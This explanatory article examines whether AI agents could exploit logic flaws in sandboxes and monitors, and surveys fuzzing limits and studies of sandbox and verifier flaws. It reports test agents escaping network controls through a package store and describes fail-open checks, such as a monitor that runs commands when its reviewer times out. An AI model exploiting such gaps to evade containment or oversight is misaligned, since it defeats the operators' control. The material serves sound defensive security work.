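# Could AI models find logic flaws in the sandboxes and monitors that contain them?

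## What are sandboxes and monitors, and what is a logic flaw in one?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, write and execute programs, open web pages and install software. Nobody can predict every command an agent will issue, so the companies and institutes that train and test agents usually run them inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, machines and networks untrusted code can reach. Many also add a monitor, which is software (sometimes an AI model) that records or reviews the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block an action.

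Sandboxes and monitors are programs, and programs contain mistakes. A logic flaw is a mistake that doesn't crash the program but makes it enforce the wrong rule or fail to enforce the right one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, which made it a practical question whether capable models can find logic flaws in the software that contains them.

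### What an agent may do during a run

OpenAI described its setup in a technical report on that incident. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, a walled-off portion of a machine. Inside it, the agent typically had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container and varied them by task. Some tasks allowed no internet access, while others let the agent fetch pages through a cache under central rules. Packages came from an internal store, so containers didn't need to contact the public registries.

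An ordinary intruder first has to get code running on the target machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that operators let an AI agent run code by design, and the remaining question is whether it can get out of the sandbox.

The model itself runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing framework, the model requests a command, and Inspect receives the request outside the sandbox and sends the command in. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* counts this separation as a security advantage, but says a sandboxed agent might one day try injection attacks on Inspect's own code. In an injection attack, the attacker crafts input so that the receiving program treats it as instructions.

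It also means that some tools run entirely outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for this part of Inspect, says that a container's network rules don't affect the web search tool, because that tool never uses the container. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the nonprofit evaluator METR's testing platform, gives a similar warning about search and code tools that a model's provider runs on its own servers. The guide says to treat enabling one of these tools as granting network access.

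### The layers around the agent

A container is the innermost layer. On Linux it is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine, with their own files, network connections and list of running programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, maintains this view. Programs make requests to the kernel, called system calls, for nearly everything they do, such as opening a file or sending data. All the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a container relies on that kernel to handle correctly every system call the agent can make, in any order and with any arguments. Some errors in handling these calls may let the agent take over the kernel, and with it everything else on the machine. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents, treats a single kernel vulnerability as sufficient for escape.

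A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. An agent that takes over this guest kernel controls only a simulated computer. To escape, it must still get through the hypervisor, the program that runs the simulation, which exposes much less to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox for agents that uses a stripped-down hypervisor called Firecracker, because it simulates only a few devices and starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. A virtual machine can still have flaws, but containment depends on a smaller piece of code than a full kernel. gVisor is an option between containers and virtual machines. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls, so an attack written for the real kernel reaches different software.

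Not everyone uses the stronger kinds of sandbox, partly because they have drawbacks. gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and on METR's platform none of the hardened options can give a task access to a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. Marchand and colleagues report that the large providers typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, while much of the open-source software for agents still relies on standard containers for speed and compatibility.

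A network filter around the container or virtual machine decides what connections the sandbox can make. At METR's "strict" setting, which METR requires for cybersecurity evaluations, the sandbox starts with no internet access and the operator lists the permitted hosts by exact name. The filter works only if the list is correct and all traffic passes through the filter. It also requires that no listed host forward the agent's requests to an unlisted one, which is easier to overlook.

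Supporting services are programs outside the sandbox that the agent is allowed to use. One example is a package store. The agent can connect to the store, and the store can connect to the internet to fetch packages. The network filter allows both connections, so only the store's own code prevents the agent from using it as a relay. In OpenAI's incident, that code failed because it contained zero-days, which are flaws its maker did not yet know about.

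A monitor watches what the agent does. METR writes that "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does," and an agent can do a good deal of harm with access that its operators granted on purpose. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person review the agent's actions live. A monitor relies on a complete record, sound judgement by the person or system reading it, and somebody acting when the alarm goes off. Keeping the record can itself slow programs down. In one of METR's virtual-machine settings, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start, and a loop of short programs managed about 35 starts a second, against about 410 in a setting without the wait. An operator in a hurry might therefore choose to record less.

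Containment code is a convenient name for all the software that a sandbox or monitor depends on to do its job, supporting services included.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers judge such code by a standard set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The report came from a US Air Force panel on computers shared by people who were not all cleared to see everything on the machine. The panel was worried about a "malicious user", someone authorized to run programs on the machine who uses them to seize control of it. In the worst case, an AI agent fits this description.

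The answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. (The name is unfortunate here. A reference monitor decides before anything happens, which makes it closer to a sandbox than to a monitor that watches and raises alarms.)

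Anderson required three things of the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing. The system must invoke it for every access. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report then applied this standard to a real system, a Honeywell computer of the time running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware compared each memory reference with the bounds of the user's own area, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a user's program had to call GCOS III to read or write any data, and most of GCOS III ran with the bounds check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If GCOS III was counted as a trusted part of the mechanism, the mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

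The second half of that argument is the important one for AI containment. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must be correct for its security to hold. For an agent in an ordinary container, this base is large. It includes the whole host kernel, the software that sets up containers, the network filter, the package store, and the evaluation program that reads the agent's output. Moving the agent into a virtual machine makes security depend much less on the host kernel, but just as much on the package store. The requirement that the check always run is no easier to meet. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates "all relevant effects", and an agent with a browser, a search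 tool and a package installer can have effects through many routes.

Anderson was also sceptical of hiring people to attack a system as a way of showing it to be secure. Their results depend too much on who they are, and if they find nothing, the security of the system is simply unknown. (No team that the panel knew of had yet come back empty-handed.)

People wrote about containing AI long before there were capable agents to contain. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed layering several dissimilar sandboxing tools so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole sandbox. They also proposed "tripwires", which resembled today's monitors, to shut a system down when it behaved oddly. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The paper was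 about machines more intelligent than people and is now mostly of historical interest.

### Three kinds of fault in containment code

Containment code can fail because of a logic flaw, a memory-safety flaw, or a misconfiguration. The table shows how each might look in a network filter.

| Kind of fault | What is wrong | Invented example | What it looks like from outside | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
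| Memory-safety flaw | The code reads or writes computer memory it should not touch | An overlong host name spills past the space set aside for it | Often a crash or corrupted data | The software's maker |
| Logic flaw | The code runs without a fault but enforces the wrong rule, or fails to enforce the right one | The filter checks web traffic and ignores another protocol that reaches the same hosts | Normal operation | The software's maker |
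| Misconfiguration | Sound software, set up so that it permits what its operators meant to forbid | Someone opens the list to every host while debugging and forgets to close it | Normal operation | The operator |

Three kinds of logic flaw matter most for sandboxes and monitors. The first is a check that can be bypassed by another route to the protected resource, as with the unchecked protocol in the table. The second is a confused deputy, a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority, such as a package store that fetches forbidden pages for an agent. The third is a check that allows an action when the check itself fails.

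The kinds of fault can overlap, as a default in Inspect shows. If a test's author supplies no configuration file for the container tool Docker, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. If the author does supply one, for example to change the memory limit, it replaces the generated file entirely, and Docker allows internet access by default. UK AISI documents this clearly, so an author who leaves the network on by mistake has misconfigured the sandbox. But the fault could also be seen as a wrong rule, because a designer could have kept the network off until somebody asked for it.

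The original confused deputy is even harder to classify. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler (a program that translates code) permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and told it to write some optional output to the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

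Hardy insists that the code that wrote the output was correct when first written and became wrong later, when somebody granted the compiler an extra permission. The permission was reasonable, and withdrawing it would have broken the statistics. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. On that view, the flaw was in the design rather than the configuration, and correcting one setting would have left the next sensitive file exposed.

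Memory-safety flaws can also overlap with logic flaws. Linux loads certain small programs into its kernel after a checker finds them safe. A logic error in the checker can lead it to approve a program that violates memory safety by reading memory it should not.

### An invented example

Suppose a file server outside the sandbox holds material for many tests, and each agent may read only the files for its own. When a request arrives, the server looks up the agent's rights in a separate database. The lookup returns "allowed" or "denied", or an error if the database fails to answer in time. The programmer wrote this:

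```
answer = look_up_rights(agent, file)
if answer == "denied":
    refuse()
else:
    send(file)
```

A developer who tests the server will find that it sends files to agents with permission and refuses agents without it. But the server refuses a request only when the database answers "denied". When the database is too busy to answer, the server gets an error instead and sends any file to any agent that asks. An agent may be able to cause this by sending more requests than the database can handle.

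The fix is to reverse the test, so that the server sends the file only if the answer is "allowed" and refuses in every other case. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made this a general principle called fail-safe defaults, which means basing access on permission rather than exclusion. METR's strict setting applies the same principle to a whole sandbox by refusing to start a run if one of the sandbox's controls is missing.

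The faulty version doesn't crash or access the wrong memory, and its settings are correct. A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for signs of failure, could trigger the error many times without detecting it.

If the server held a public library catalogue, sending the file during a database outage would be helpful. The code is wrong here only because it breaks a rule that appears nowhere in the program: no agent may ever receive a file it has no right to. Engineers call this kind of rule, which must always hold, a security invariant. It belongs in a specification, a precise statement of what the program should and should not do, but many programs have never had a specification.

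The same few lines could also appear in a monitor. For example, a monitor might send each of an agent's commands to an AI reviewer and let the command run if no verdict arrives within thirty seconds, so that the evaluation does not stall. The monitor's author may well have thought of the timeout as a convenience, but an agent that can keep the reviewer busy for thirty seconds can run commands without a verdict.

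## Why do fuzzers miss logic flaws?

Fuzzing is a popular automatic method for finding security flaws, so anyone hardening a sandbox is likely to start with it. It will find some flaws, mostly in how the code handles memory, but it will often miss logic flaws for two reasons. The fuzzer may never produce an input that triggers the flaw, or it may produce one and report nothing because its oracle (the test for whether the program behaved wrongly) doesn't detect the error. More computing power helps the fuzzer reach more flaws, up to a point, but it doesn't improve the oracle.

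### The fuzzer's loop

The earliest fuzzers, from 1990, fed programs random input and waited for a crash. Random input seldom gets far. For example, a program that opens images will reject nearly every random file after a few bytes. Most fuzzers now use coverage, a record of which parts of the program have run, to guide the search. Ding and Le Goues set out the procedure in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*.

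A developer first writes a harness, a short function that takes bytes from the fuzzer, turns them into whatever the program expects and runs the program on them. The developer also supplies a few sample inputs, which start off a pool. The fuzzer then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. Pick an input from the pool.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit or adding one to a number.
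3. Run the program on the mutated input and record which code ran.
4. If the program failed, report the failure and save the input.
5. If the program didn't fail but ran some code that no earlier input had reached, add the mutated input to the pool. Otherwise throw it away.

Step 5 makes the method powerful. An image file with a valid header gets further into the program than one without, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it again. After millions of rounds, the pool contains inputs that run code deep inside the program, even though nobody has described the image format to the fuzzer.

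Fuzzers miss logic flaws at step 4, where a failure means a crash, a run that takes too long, or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and that stops the program if it is false. Developers can also compile the program with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program when it makes an error that might not crash it, such as reading memory outside the space set aside for it or using a value that it never set. These checks have the same meaning in every program. Reading past the end of a buffer is a mistake in both a web browser and a sandbox, so the fuzzer needs no information about what either program is for.

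### Reaching the flaw

Suppose a flaw appears only when a 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. There are 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A fast fuzzer, running the program 10,000 times a second, will need about 5 days on average to hit the right one by chance. If the flaw needs two such numbers, and nothing visible happens until both are right, there are 2^64 combinations and the same fuzzer will need about 58 million years.

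Coverage can rescue the fuzzer if the program checks the numbers separately:

```
if a == 271828182:
    if b == 314159265:
        fail()
```

When `a` is right, the program reaches the second line for the first time. The fuzzer keeps that input and then searches for `b`, so the whole search takes about 10 days. Some fuzzers also split each comparison into four, one for each byte, so that every correct byte counts as new coverage. A byte has only 256 possible values, so finding all eight takes about 2,000 guesses if each guess changes the right byte. That takes a fraction of a second.

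Which code a fuzzer can reach depends heavily on whether the program responds differently to partly correct inputs, and on whether the fuzzer can detect the difference. In *TEPHRA* (2025), Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler measured this for 31 fuzzers and variants. They generated small programs that each contained one obstacle, such as a chain of nested comparisons, and gave every fuzzer 60 attempts of up to an hour at each. The experiment covered 26 types of obstacle and used 37.4 years of processor time.

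AFL, an older fuzzer on which many others build, did not reliably get past a single 32-bit comparison. At 10,000 runs a second, a fuzzer can try less than 1% of the possible values in an hour. Angora, which uses a gradient-like search to find the right number, got through chains of 2,048 comparisons. One version of AFL++, AFL's successor, could solve 64 nested comparisons of unsigned 32-bit numbers but only about three of signed ones. It was also the only fuzzer that solved any chain of comparisons between decimal numbers. On checksums, where a nearly correct input looks no better than any other wrong one, no fuzzer did better than random bytes. KLEE, a tool that works out inputs by solving equations, solved checksums over as many as 128 bytes.

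These conditions were easy because the programs contained almost nothing except the obstacle, so Sarafov and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what the fuzzers can do in practice. They also report that two nested comparisons of decimal numbers in ImageMagick, a popular image-processing program, have stopped every fuzzer in Google's OSS-Fuzz service.

OSS-Fuzz continuously tests more than 1,300 open-source projects for free, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three that still had serious flaws after years in the programme. Some of the reasons are simple gaps in testing. GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. It had two harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library,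 has 139 harnesses. Poppler, which displays PDF files, had 60% coverage, but the document viewer that used it also loaded a library for an obscure 1990s format, and that library wasn't fuzzed. A critical flaw there put anyone who opened a malicious file at risk. In Exiv2, an image-metadata library, the gap was in the code that writes files, because researchers tend to concentrate on the code that reads them.

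Covering all the code would not have been enough either. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times without incident, although the function divides by zero when one field in the request is exactly 4,312. The line with the division counted as covered after the first run, so coverage no longer guided the fuzzer toward any particular value of the field. Coverage also doesn't record the order in which blocks of code run, even though a different order can leave the program in a very different state.

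Fuzzers can miss many bugs even with a near-perfect oracle. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) tested thirteen fuzzers on 112 known bugs in seven real programs, with markers in the code that signalled whenever an input triggered a bug. Each fuzzer ran ten times on every program, for 48 hours each time. Together they triggered 43 of the bugs at least once, and AFL++ alone triggered 37. The fuzzers missed the other 69 because they never generated an input that triggered them. In some programs, they had run the faulty code many times without supplying the values that made it misbehave.

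Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) got an even worse result in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using about 83.5 years of processor time in total. Most of the bugs were synthetic ones that a tool had inserted, and the fuzzers found many of those. The targets also contained 50 real bugs from the public register of vulnerabilities, and no fuzzer found any of them. Bundt and colleagues suggest this is because the tool had placed its bugs close to the path that ordinary inputs take through the program, whereas real bugs tend to lie further away. The result doesn't imply a general success rate of zero, since the 50 bugs were in just three programs and OSS-Fuzz has found thousands of real bugs elsewhere.

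 There is a selection effect too. A program's known bugs leave out whatever its developers found and fixed by fuzzing before release.

Buying more machines is an expensive way to find new bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and found that twice as many machines will find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional new bug takes exponentially more effort. They compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder.

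Containment code is also hard to fuzz because its behaviour often depends on things outside the input. Sarafov and colleagues list file permissions, network access, timing and the interleaving of parallel tasks among the obstacles that fuzzers meet, but they left these out of the experiment because most fuzzers, by design, cannot get past them. The flaw in the file server of the previous section appears only when a database fails to respond, and the bytes in a request don't encode whether the database is busy. Fuzzers also tend to stop each run after a few milliseconds to keep their speed up, while a database lookup may take seconds to time out. Even if a run did fail for this reason, the failure might not recur on the next attempt, and Ding and Le Goues report that OSS-Fuzz usually ignores failures it can't reproduce.

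### Recognising the flaw

Even if the fuzzer reaches the file server's flaw, it can retrieve any number of forbidden files without reporting a bug, because wrongly allowing a request sets off none of the alarms in step 4.

Coverage doesn't help the fuzzer find this flaw. The faulty check tests only whether the answer was "denied", so an error and a genuine "allowed" take the same branch. Within those few lines of code, a wrongful disclosure produces the same coverage as a proper one, so the fuzzer will discard the input because it adds no new coverage.

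Researchers in software testing call this the oracle problem. The best measurement of it is in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2023), by Görz, Mathis and colleagues. They took seven programs that had survived 48 hours of fuzzing without a crash and planted 141,278 small errors in them, such as changing a "less than" to a "greater than or equal to" in a check on the length of a message. AFL++, the best of the four fuzzers tested, ran the altered code in 30.9% of cases and detected 8.8% of all the errors. It missed more than two thirds of the errors whose code it had run. Adding a sanitizer for memory errors raised the detection rate to 9.1%.

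Not all of those misses are due to the oracle, because a fuzzer can run an altered line without supplying a value for which the alteration matters. Görz and colleagues therefore manually examined 100 planted errors that were still undetected after another 24 hours of fuzzing. Eleven did not change the program's behaviour, and five might have caused a crash. The other 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that were unlikely ever to crash it.

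Görz and colleagues also checked whether errors planted at random have much to do with real vulnerabilities. They found that for 71 of 100 recent vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, one of their small alterations to the repaired program would bring the vulnerability back. Several of the repairs added a check and refused the request if it failed, and a single wrong condition can undo a repair like that.

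The record of what fuzzers do find fits this picture. Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020:

| What the bug mainly threatens or indicates | Share of bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 52% | Timeouts, running out of memory, crashes |
| Unintended program logic | 23% | Integer overflow, failed assertions, division by zero |
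| Confidentiality of memory | 14% | Reading past the end of a buffer |
| Integrity of memory | 2% | Writing past the end of a buffer |

At first sight the second row contradicts the argument, since almost a quarter of the bugs involved faulty logic. But these are the kinds of faulty logic that set off a general alarm. A sum that overflows is an error in any program, and a sanitizer can flag it without reference to the program's purpose. A permission check that says yes to the wrong agent would appear nowhere in the table unless it happened to cause one of these symptoms. (The study counts only bugs that the fuzzers found, so it can't show how many flaws of that kind the 316 projects contained.)

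Failed assertions, about 7% of the total, are the exception. An assertion can express a rule specific to one program, so where a programmer had written such a rule, the fuzzer could find inputs that broke it.

### Giving the fuzzer a better oracle

The main reply to the pessimistic view of fuzzing is that the loop works just as well with a different test in step 4, and developers can supply one in several ways.

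In differential testing, the fuzzer runs two programs that should agree and reports any input on which they differ. Compiler developers have long done something similar by compiling random programs with and without optimisation and checking that the two versions behave alike. A team replacing its network filter could send the same connection requests to the old filter and the new one. Any disagreement would mean that at least one of them was wrong. The method needs a second implementation, and it misses any mistake that both share.

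When there is no second program to compare against, a tester may still know how a program's outputs for related inputs should relate to each other. Researchers call this a metamorphic relation. For example, removing one of an agent's permissions should never let it read more files than before. A tester can check this without knowing which files the agent should be able to read before or after the change.

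Property-based testing is the most direct of the three methods. The developer writes down a property that must always hold, and the tool searches for an input that violates it. For the file server, the property takes two lines:

```
if file_was_sent:
    assert (agent, file) in permitted_list
```

The fuzzer also needs a way to reach the flaw. Developers can provide one with fault injection, which GitHub recommends for code that rarely runs. The harness makes some operations fail, by cutting a connection or returning a timeout, so that nobody has to wait for a real outage. With the assertion and a simulated database failure, an ordinary fuzzer would probably find the file server's flaw within seconds. The person who wrote the assertion only had to know who was allowed to read which files, and need not have thought about database failures.

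Static analysers, which examine code without running it, can apply custom rules too. A developer could write a rule that flags any permission check that tests for "denied" when it should test for "allowed". Hassler and colleagues point out that such rules can catch logic flaws that fuzzing can't detect without a specialised oracle. The drawback is noise. In their experiment on memory errors, five analysers produced over 44,000 reports. Two researchers checked the relevant ones by hand and found that the tools had correctly identified 12 of the 112 known bugs. Someone would have to write a narrow rule for a particular codebase, but it should do better than these tools did.

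The fuzzer LogicFuzz shows what purpose-built oracles can achieve. It tests programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories, power stations and water works. Their manufacturers supply built-in instructions for tasks such as moving a motor or copying data. When one of these instructions goes wrong, the controller may stall, lose its network connection or carry on in a wrong state, and a fuzzer that waits for a crash would miss much of this. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues built LogicFuzz to find such bugs and presented it at a security conference in February 2026, in *An LLM-Driven Fuzzing Framework for Detecting Logic Instruction Bugs in PLCs*.

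Cheng and colleagues used the manufacturers' documentation to write 56 oracles, which check the controller's logs, status lights and communications for signs of trouble. LogicFuzz parses example code to work out how each instruction depends on others. A language model reads the manuals for limits on the instruction's inputs and clues to likely bugs, then writes test programs that use the instruction properly, since a malformed program won't compile. The team tested 338 instructions on six controllers from three manufacturers and got 514 alerts. Of these, 147 were false alarms caused by network replies that arrived after the oracle's deadline. The rest led to 19 distinct bugs, four of them previously unknown. The queries to the language model cost about $146, and sorting through the alerts took four hours of human work.

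The "logic" in the paper's title refers to the instructions, though, not to the kind of flaw. More than half of the 19 bugs were missing boundary checks, and many of them corrupted memory or halted the controller. The bug most relevant to containment was in an instruction for writing files, which would write outside the control program's own directory, much like Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing file because it had permission to. There is no sign of failure when such a write succeeds, but LogicFuzz caught the bug because one of its checks watched protected directories for changes, in effect enforcing a security invariant that nothing in them may change.

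Sandbox developers could do the same, and it should be easy for some parts of a sandbox. But Cheng and colleagues had manuals that explained what each instruction was supposed to do. A filter or file server that an evaluation team wrote for itself may have no such document, in which case developers would first have to find out what the team intended.

A second difficulty is that the most important invariants concern the whole system. For example, the rule "no evaluation machine can reach the internet" depends on the network filter, the package store and every other service the agent can use. Each of these may meet its own specification while the combination breaks the rule. A harness normally tests one component so that it can run 10,000 tests a second. If testing the complete system takes one second per run, guessing even a single 16-bit value takes about 18 hours.

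Monitors are even harder to test. A developer can state that no command may run without a verdict, and a fuzzer with fault injection could test that rule by delaying the reviewer. But the fuzzer can't check whether the verdict was right. Developers have an AI model or a person judge commands because they can't write down a rule that separates harmful commands from harmless ones, and without such a rule they have nothing to put in step 4.

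## How often do sandboxes and monitors fail through logic flaws?

Nobody has published a single figure that answers this question. The available counts cover different software, classify flaws by different rules and seldom have a category for logic flaws. Still, they suggest that logic flaws are common, and are the main kind of flaw in code that decides what to allow. The most relevant sample covers flaws in the checker that vets small programs before Linux runs them in its kernel. About four in five of those were logic flaws.

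All these figures are shares of known flaws. None of the studies measured how often a sandbox or monitor fails per year of use or per attempt to get past it.

### Bugs in ordinary software

In 2006, Li, Tan and colleagues, in *Have Things Changed Now?*, read randomly chosen bug reports from the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. They kept the 362 that described a fault in the running program with a known cause and a fix. They then sorted these by cause into memory bugs, concurrency bugs (mistakes in coordinating tasks that run at the same time) and "semantic" bugs, where the program does something its designers didn't intend. Between 81% and 87% were semantic. Tan, Liu and colleagues, in *Bug Characteristics in Open Source Software*, enlarged the sample in 2014 and added the Linux kernel:

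| Software | Bugs examined | Memory | Concurrency | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 339 | 11.8% | 1.2% | 87.0% |
| Apache | 97 | 12.4% | 5.2% | 82.5% |
| Linux kernel | 147 | 16.3% | 13.6% | 70.1% |

Most of these bugs had nothing to do with security, so the semantic share of security flaws is more useful here. Li and colleagues classified all 257 entries for Mozilla and Apache in the US National Vulnerability Database and found that 72% to 84% were semantic. Tan and colleagues found 62% to 72% among 1,387 entries, and most of the rest were memory bugs. The lower figures don't show that semantic flaws became rarer, because Li's team classified the entries by hand while Tan's team converted the database's own labels, and almost half of Tan's entries came from the kernel.

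"Semantic" is also much broader than "logic flaw". Both teams used it for every bug that didn't fit the other two categories, so it includes typos, missing features and buttons that do the wrong thing. Some semantic bugs crash the program, which a fuzzer would detect. A few logic flaws were probably counted as concurrency bugs instead, for example where a program checks a file and another task swaps it before the program opens it. Overall, 62% to 72% is closer to an upper limit on the share of logic flaws than an estimate of it.

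Two other findings from Tan and colleagues depend less on that definition. Only 11% to 27% of the bugs caused a crash, and most of the others made the program do the wrong thing without stopping. Memory bugs also became a smaller share of the total as Mozilla and Linux matured, and Tan and colleagues think better detection tools may be the reason. If so, logic flaws should make up a high share of the flaws in heavily tested containment code, even if it has few flaws in total.

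### Flaws in sandboxes

Java had one of the first widely used sandboxes. Web pages could include small Java programs called applets, and the sandbox was supposed to stop them from doing much beyond displaying documents and contacting the server they came from. In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public Java exploits. After testing them and merging duplicates, they had 61 that worked, and 56 of those bypassed the sandbox completely.

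Holzinger and colleagues broke each exploit into steps and identified nine weaknesses that the exploits relied on, often several at a time. They didn't separate logic flaws from memory-safety flaws, but most of the nine weaknesses concern permissions. 32 exploits used classes reserved for Java's own code, and 22 used a confused deputy. Nine exploits used the weakness closest to memory safety, which includes making Java treat an object as the wrong type.

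The confused deputies came from exceptions to Java's usual permission check. When a program asked for something sensitive, Java normally checked all the code in the chain of calls behind the request and refused if any of it lacked permission. Some methods, however, checked only the immediate caller, so an applet could get something it had no right to by going through a trusted class that passed on its request. More than 20 exploits relied on privileges granted implicitly in this way, while only four abused code that raised its privileges explicitly. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that explicit privileges are easier to control, which fits Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler couldn't indicate whose authority it was using.

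Java also kept a list of packages that applets could not load, which grew from four entries in Java 1.7.0 to 47 in Java 1.8.0u92. Applets could load any package not on the list, which is the reverse of fail-safe defaults.

One company, Security Explorations, supplied 52 of the 87 exploits, so the mix of weaknesses must partly reflect what its researchers were good at finding.

*Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes* (Reeves, Tian and colleagues) examined 59 vulnerabilities published between January 2016 and March 2021 in 11 container runtimes, the programs that set up and start containers. Public exploits existed for 28 of the vulnerabilities, and 13 of those 28 let an attacker escape to the host. The underlying cause of all 13 escapes was that the runtime had left a component of the host exposed inside the container.

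Reeves and colleagues don't say how many of these were logic flaws either. But a runtime that exposes a host component has failed to enforce the right boundary, whatever the mistake in the code. The 59 vulnerabilities include some in the stronger kinds of sandbox, with three in gVisor and five in Kata, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. The study excludes escapes through the kernel or misconfiguration, so it can't show how common runtime flaws are among all escapes.

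Sandboxes sold for AI agents are too new to have a comparable record, but researchers have begun to report flaws in them. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to a forbidden server through an approved one. The security startup AIR found the flaw and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In October 2026, AIR said Vercel was still working out how to fix it.

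### A program that judges other programs

The best evidence on logic flaws comes from eBPF, the Linux system for loading small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A verifier checks each program without running it. It goes through the instructions and tracks what it can infer about each value, for example that a number must be between 0 and 63. If the program uses that number to pick an item from a table of 64, the verifier can approve the lookup.

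The verifier may approve a dangerous program if one of these inferences is wrong. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) adds that the verifier is increasingly hard to keep correct because it is large and developers make many changes to it for every kernel release.

Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, assembled 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025, mostly from the records of repairs to the kernel. They drew a sample of 642 and examined each to determine which mechanism had failed. The verifier accounted for 114:

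| What went wrong in the verifier | Flaws |
|---|---|
| It misjudged the range of values a number could take | 30 |
| It drew a wrong conclusion about a pointer or a type | 29 |
| It went wrong when combining, skipping or rewriting parts of a program | 21 |
| It had a wrong model of what a kernel function does | 14 |
| Other mistakes in the verifier's code | 20 |

The first four rows are errors of reasoning about the program under examination. They add up to 94 flaws, or 82%.

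One of them arose from a simple oversight. Some eBPF pointers may be empty, and a program must not do arithmetic on one before checking it. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of those pointer types and allowed arithmetic on any type not listed. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type that belonged on the list, but nobody added it. As a result, the verifier's record of a value could differ from the real value, and an attacker could use the difference to read and write kernel memory. With fail-safe defaults, the same oversight would only have caused the verifier to reject some safe programs.

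The 82% applies only to the verifier. Almost two thirds of the sampled flaws were in the runtime, the part of the kernel that approved programs interact with, and concurrency errors were the largest group there. In a sandbox for AI agents, the permission checks resemble the verifier, while the code that starts containers and moves data is more like the runtime.

The figure is also approximate. Chen and colleagues left out types of weakness with fewer than 100 recorded flaws, including access control and information exposure, where one would expect logic flaws. They took at least 50 flaws from each remaining type, which gives the rarer types extra weight.

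Chen and colleagues also labelled the flaws using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Under those labels, the largest category in the verifier was memory-bounds errors, at 27%. This is compatible with their other classification, because the same flaw can fit both descriptions, but someone who counted only the catalogue labels could easily conclude that the verifier's main problem was memory safety.

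### Recurring mistakes in monitors

Some security monitors intercept a program's system calls and decide whether to let each one through to the kernel. In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Tal Garfinkel described the mistakes that came up over several rounds of building such a monitor. Many of them arise when the monitor's information about the system doesn't match the system itself.

A tool that checks system calls needs information that the kernel already has, such as which file the program is referring to. If the tool keeps its own record, it must update that record exactly as the kernel would, even in unusual cases. Otherwise, it may apply a correct policy to the wrong file. Getting the information from the kernel is usually safer than maintaining a second copy.

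The information can also go out of date if something changes a request after a tool checks it but before the kernel reads it again. The check and the action should therefore use the same copy, and the monitored program must not be able to alter it.

eBPF has a related problem, because a compiler translates each program into machine code after the verifier has approved it. Chen and colleagues attributed 54 of their sampled flaws to this compiler. In one case, it added an instruction that was not in the approved program, which made the program use the wrong memory address. Even a perfect verifier would have missed this, since the program it examined was safe.

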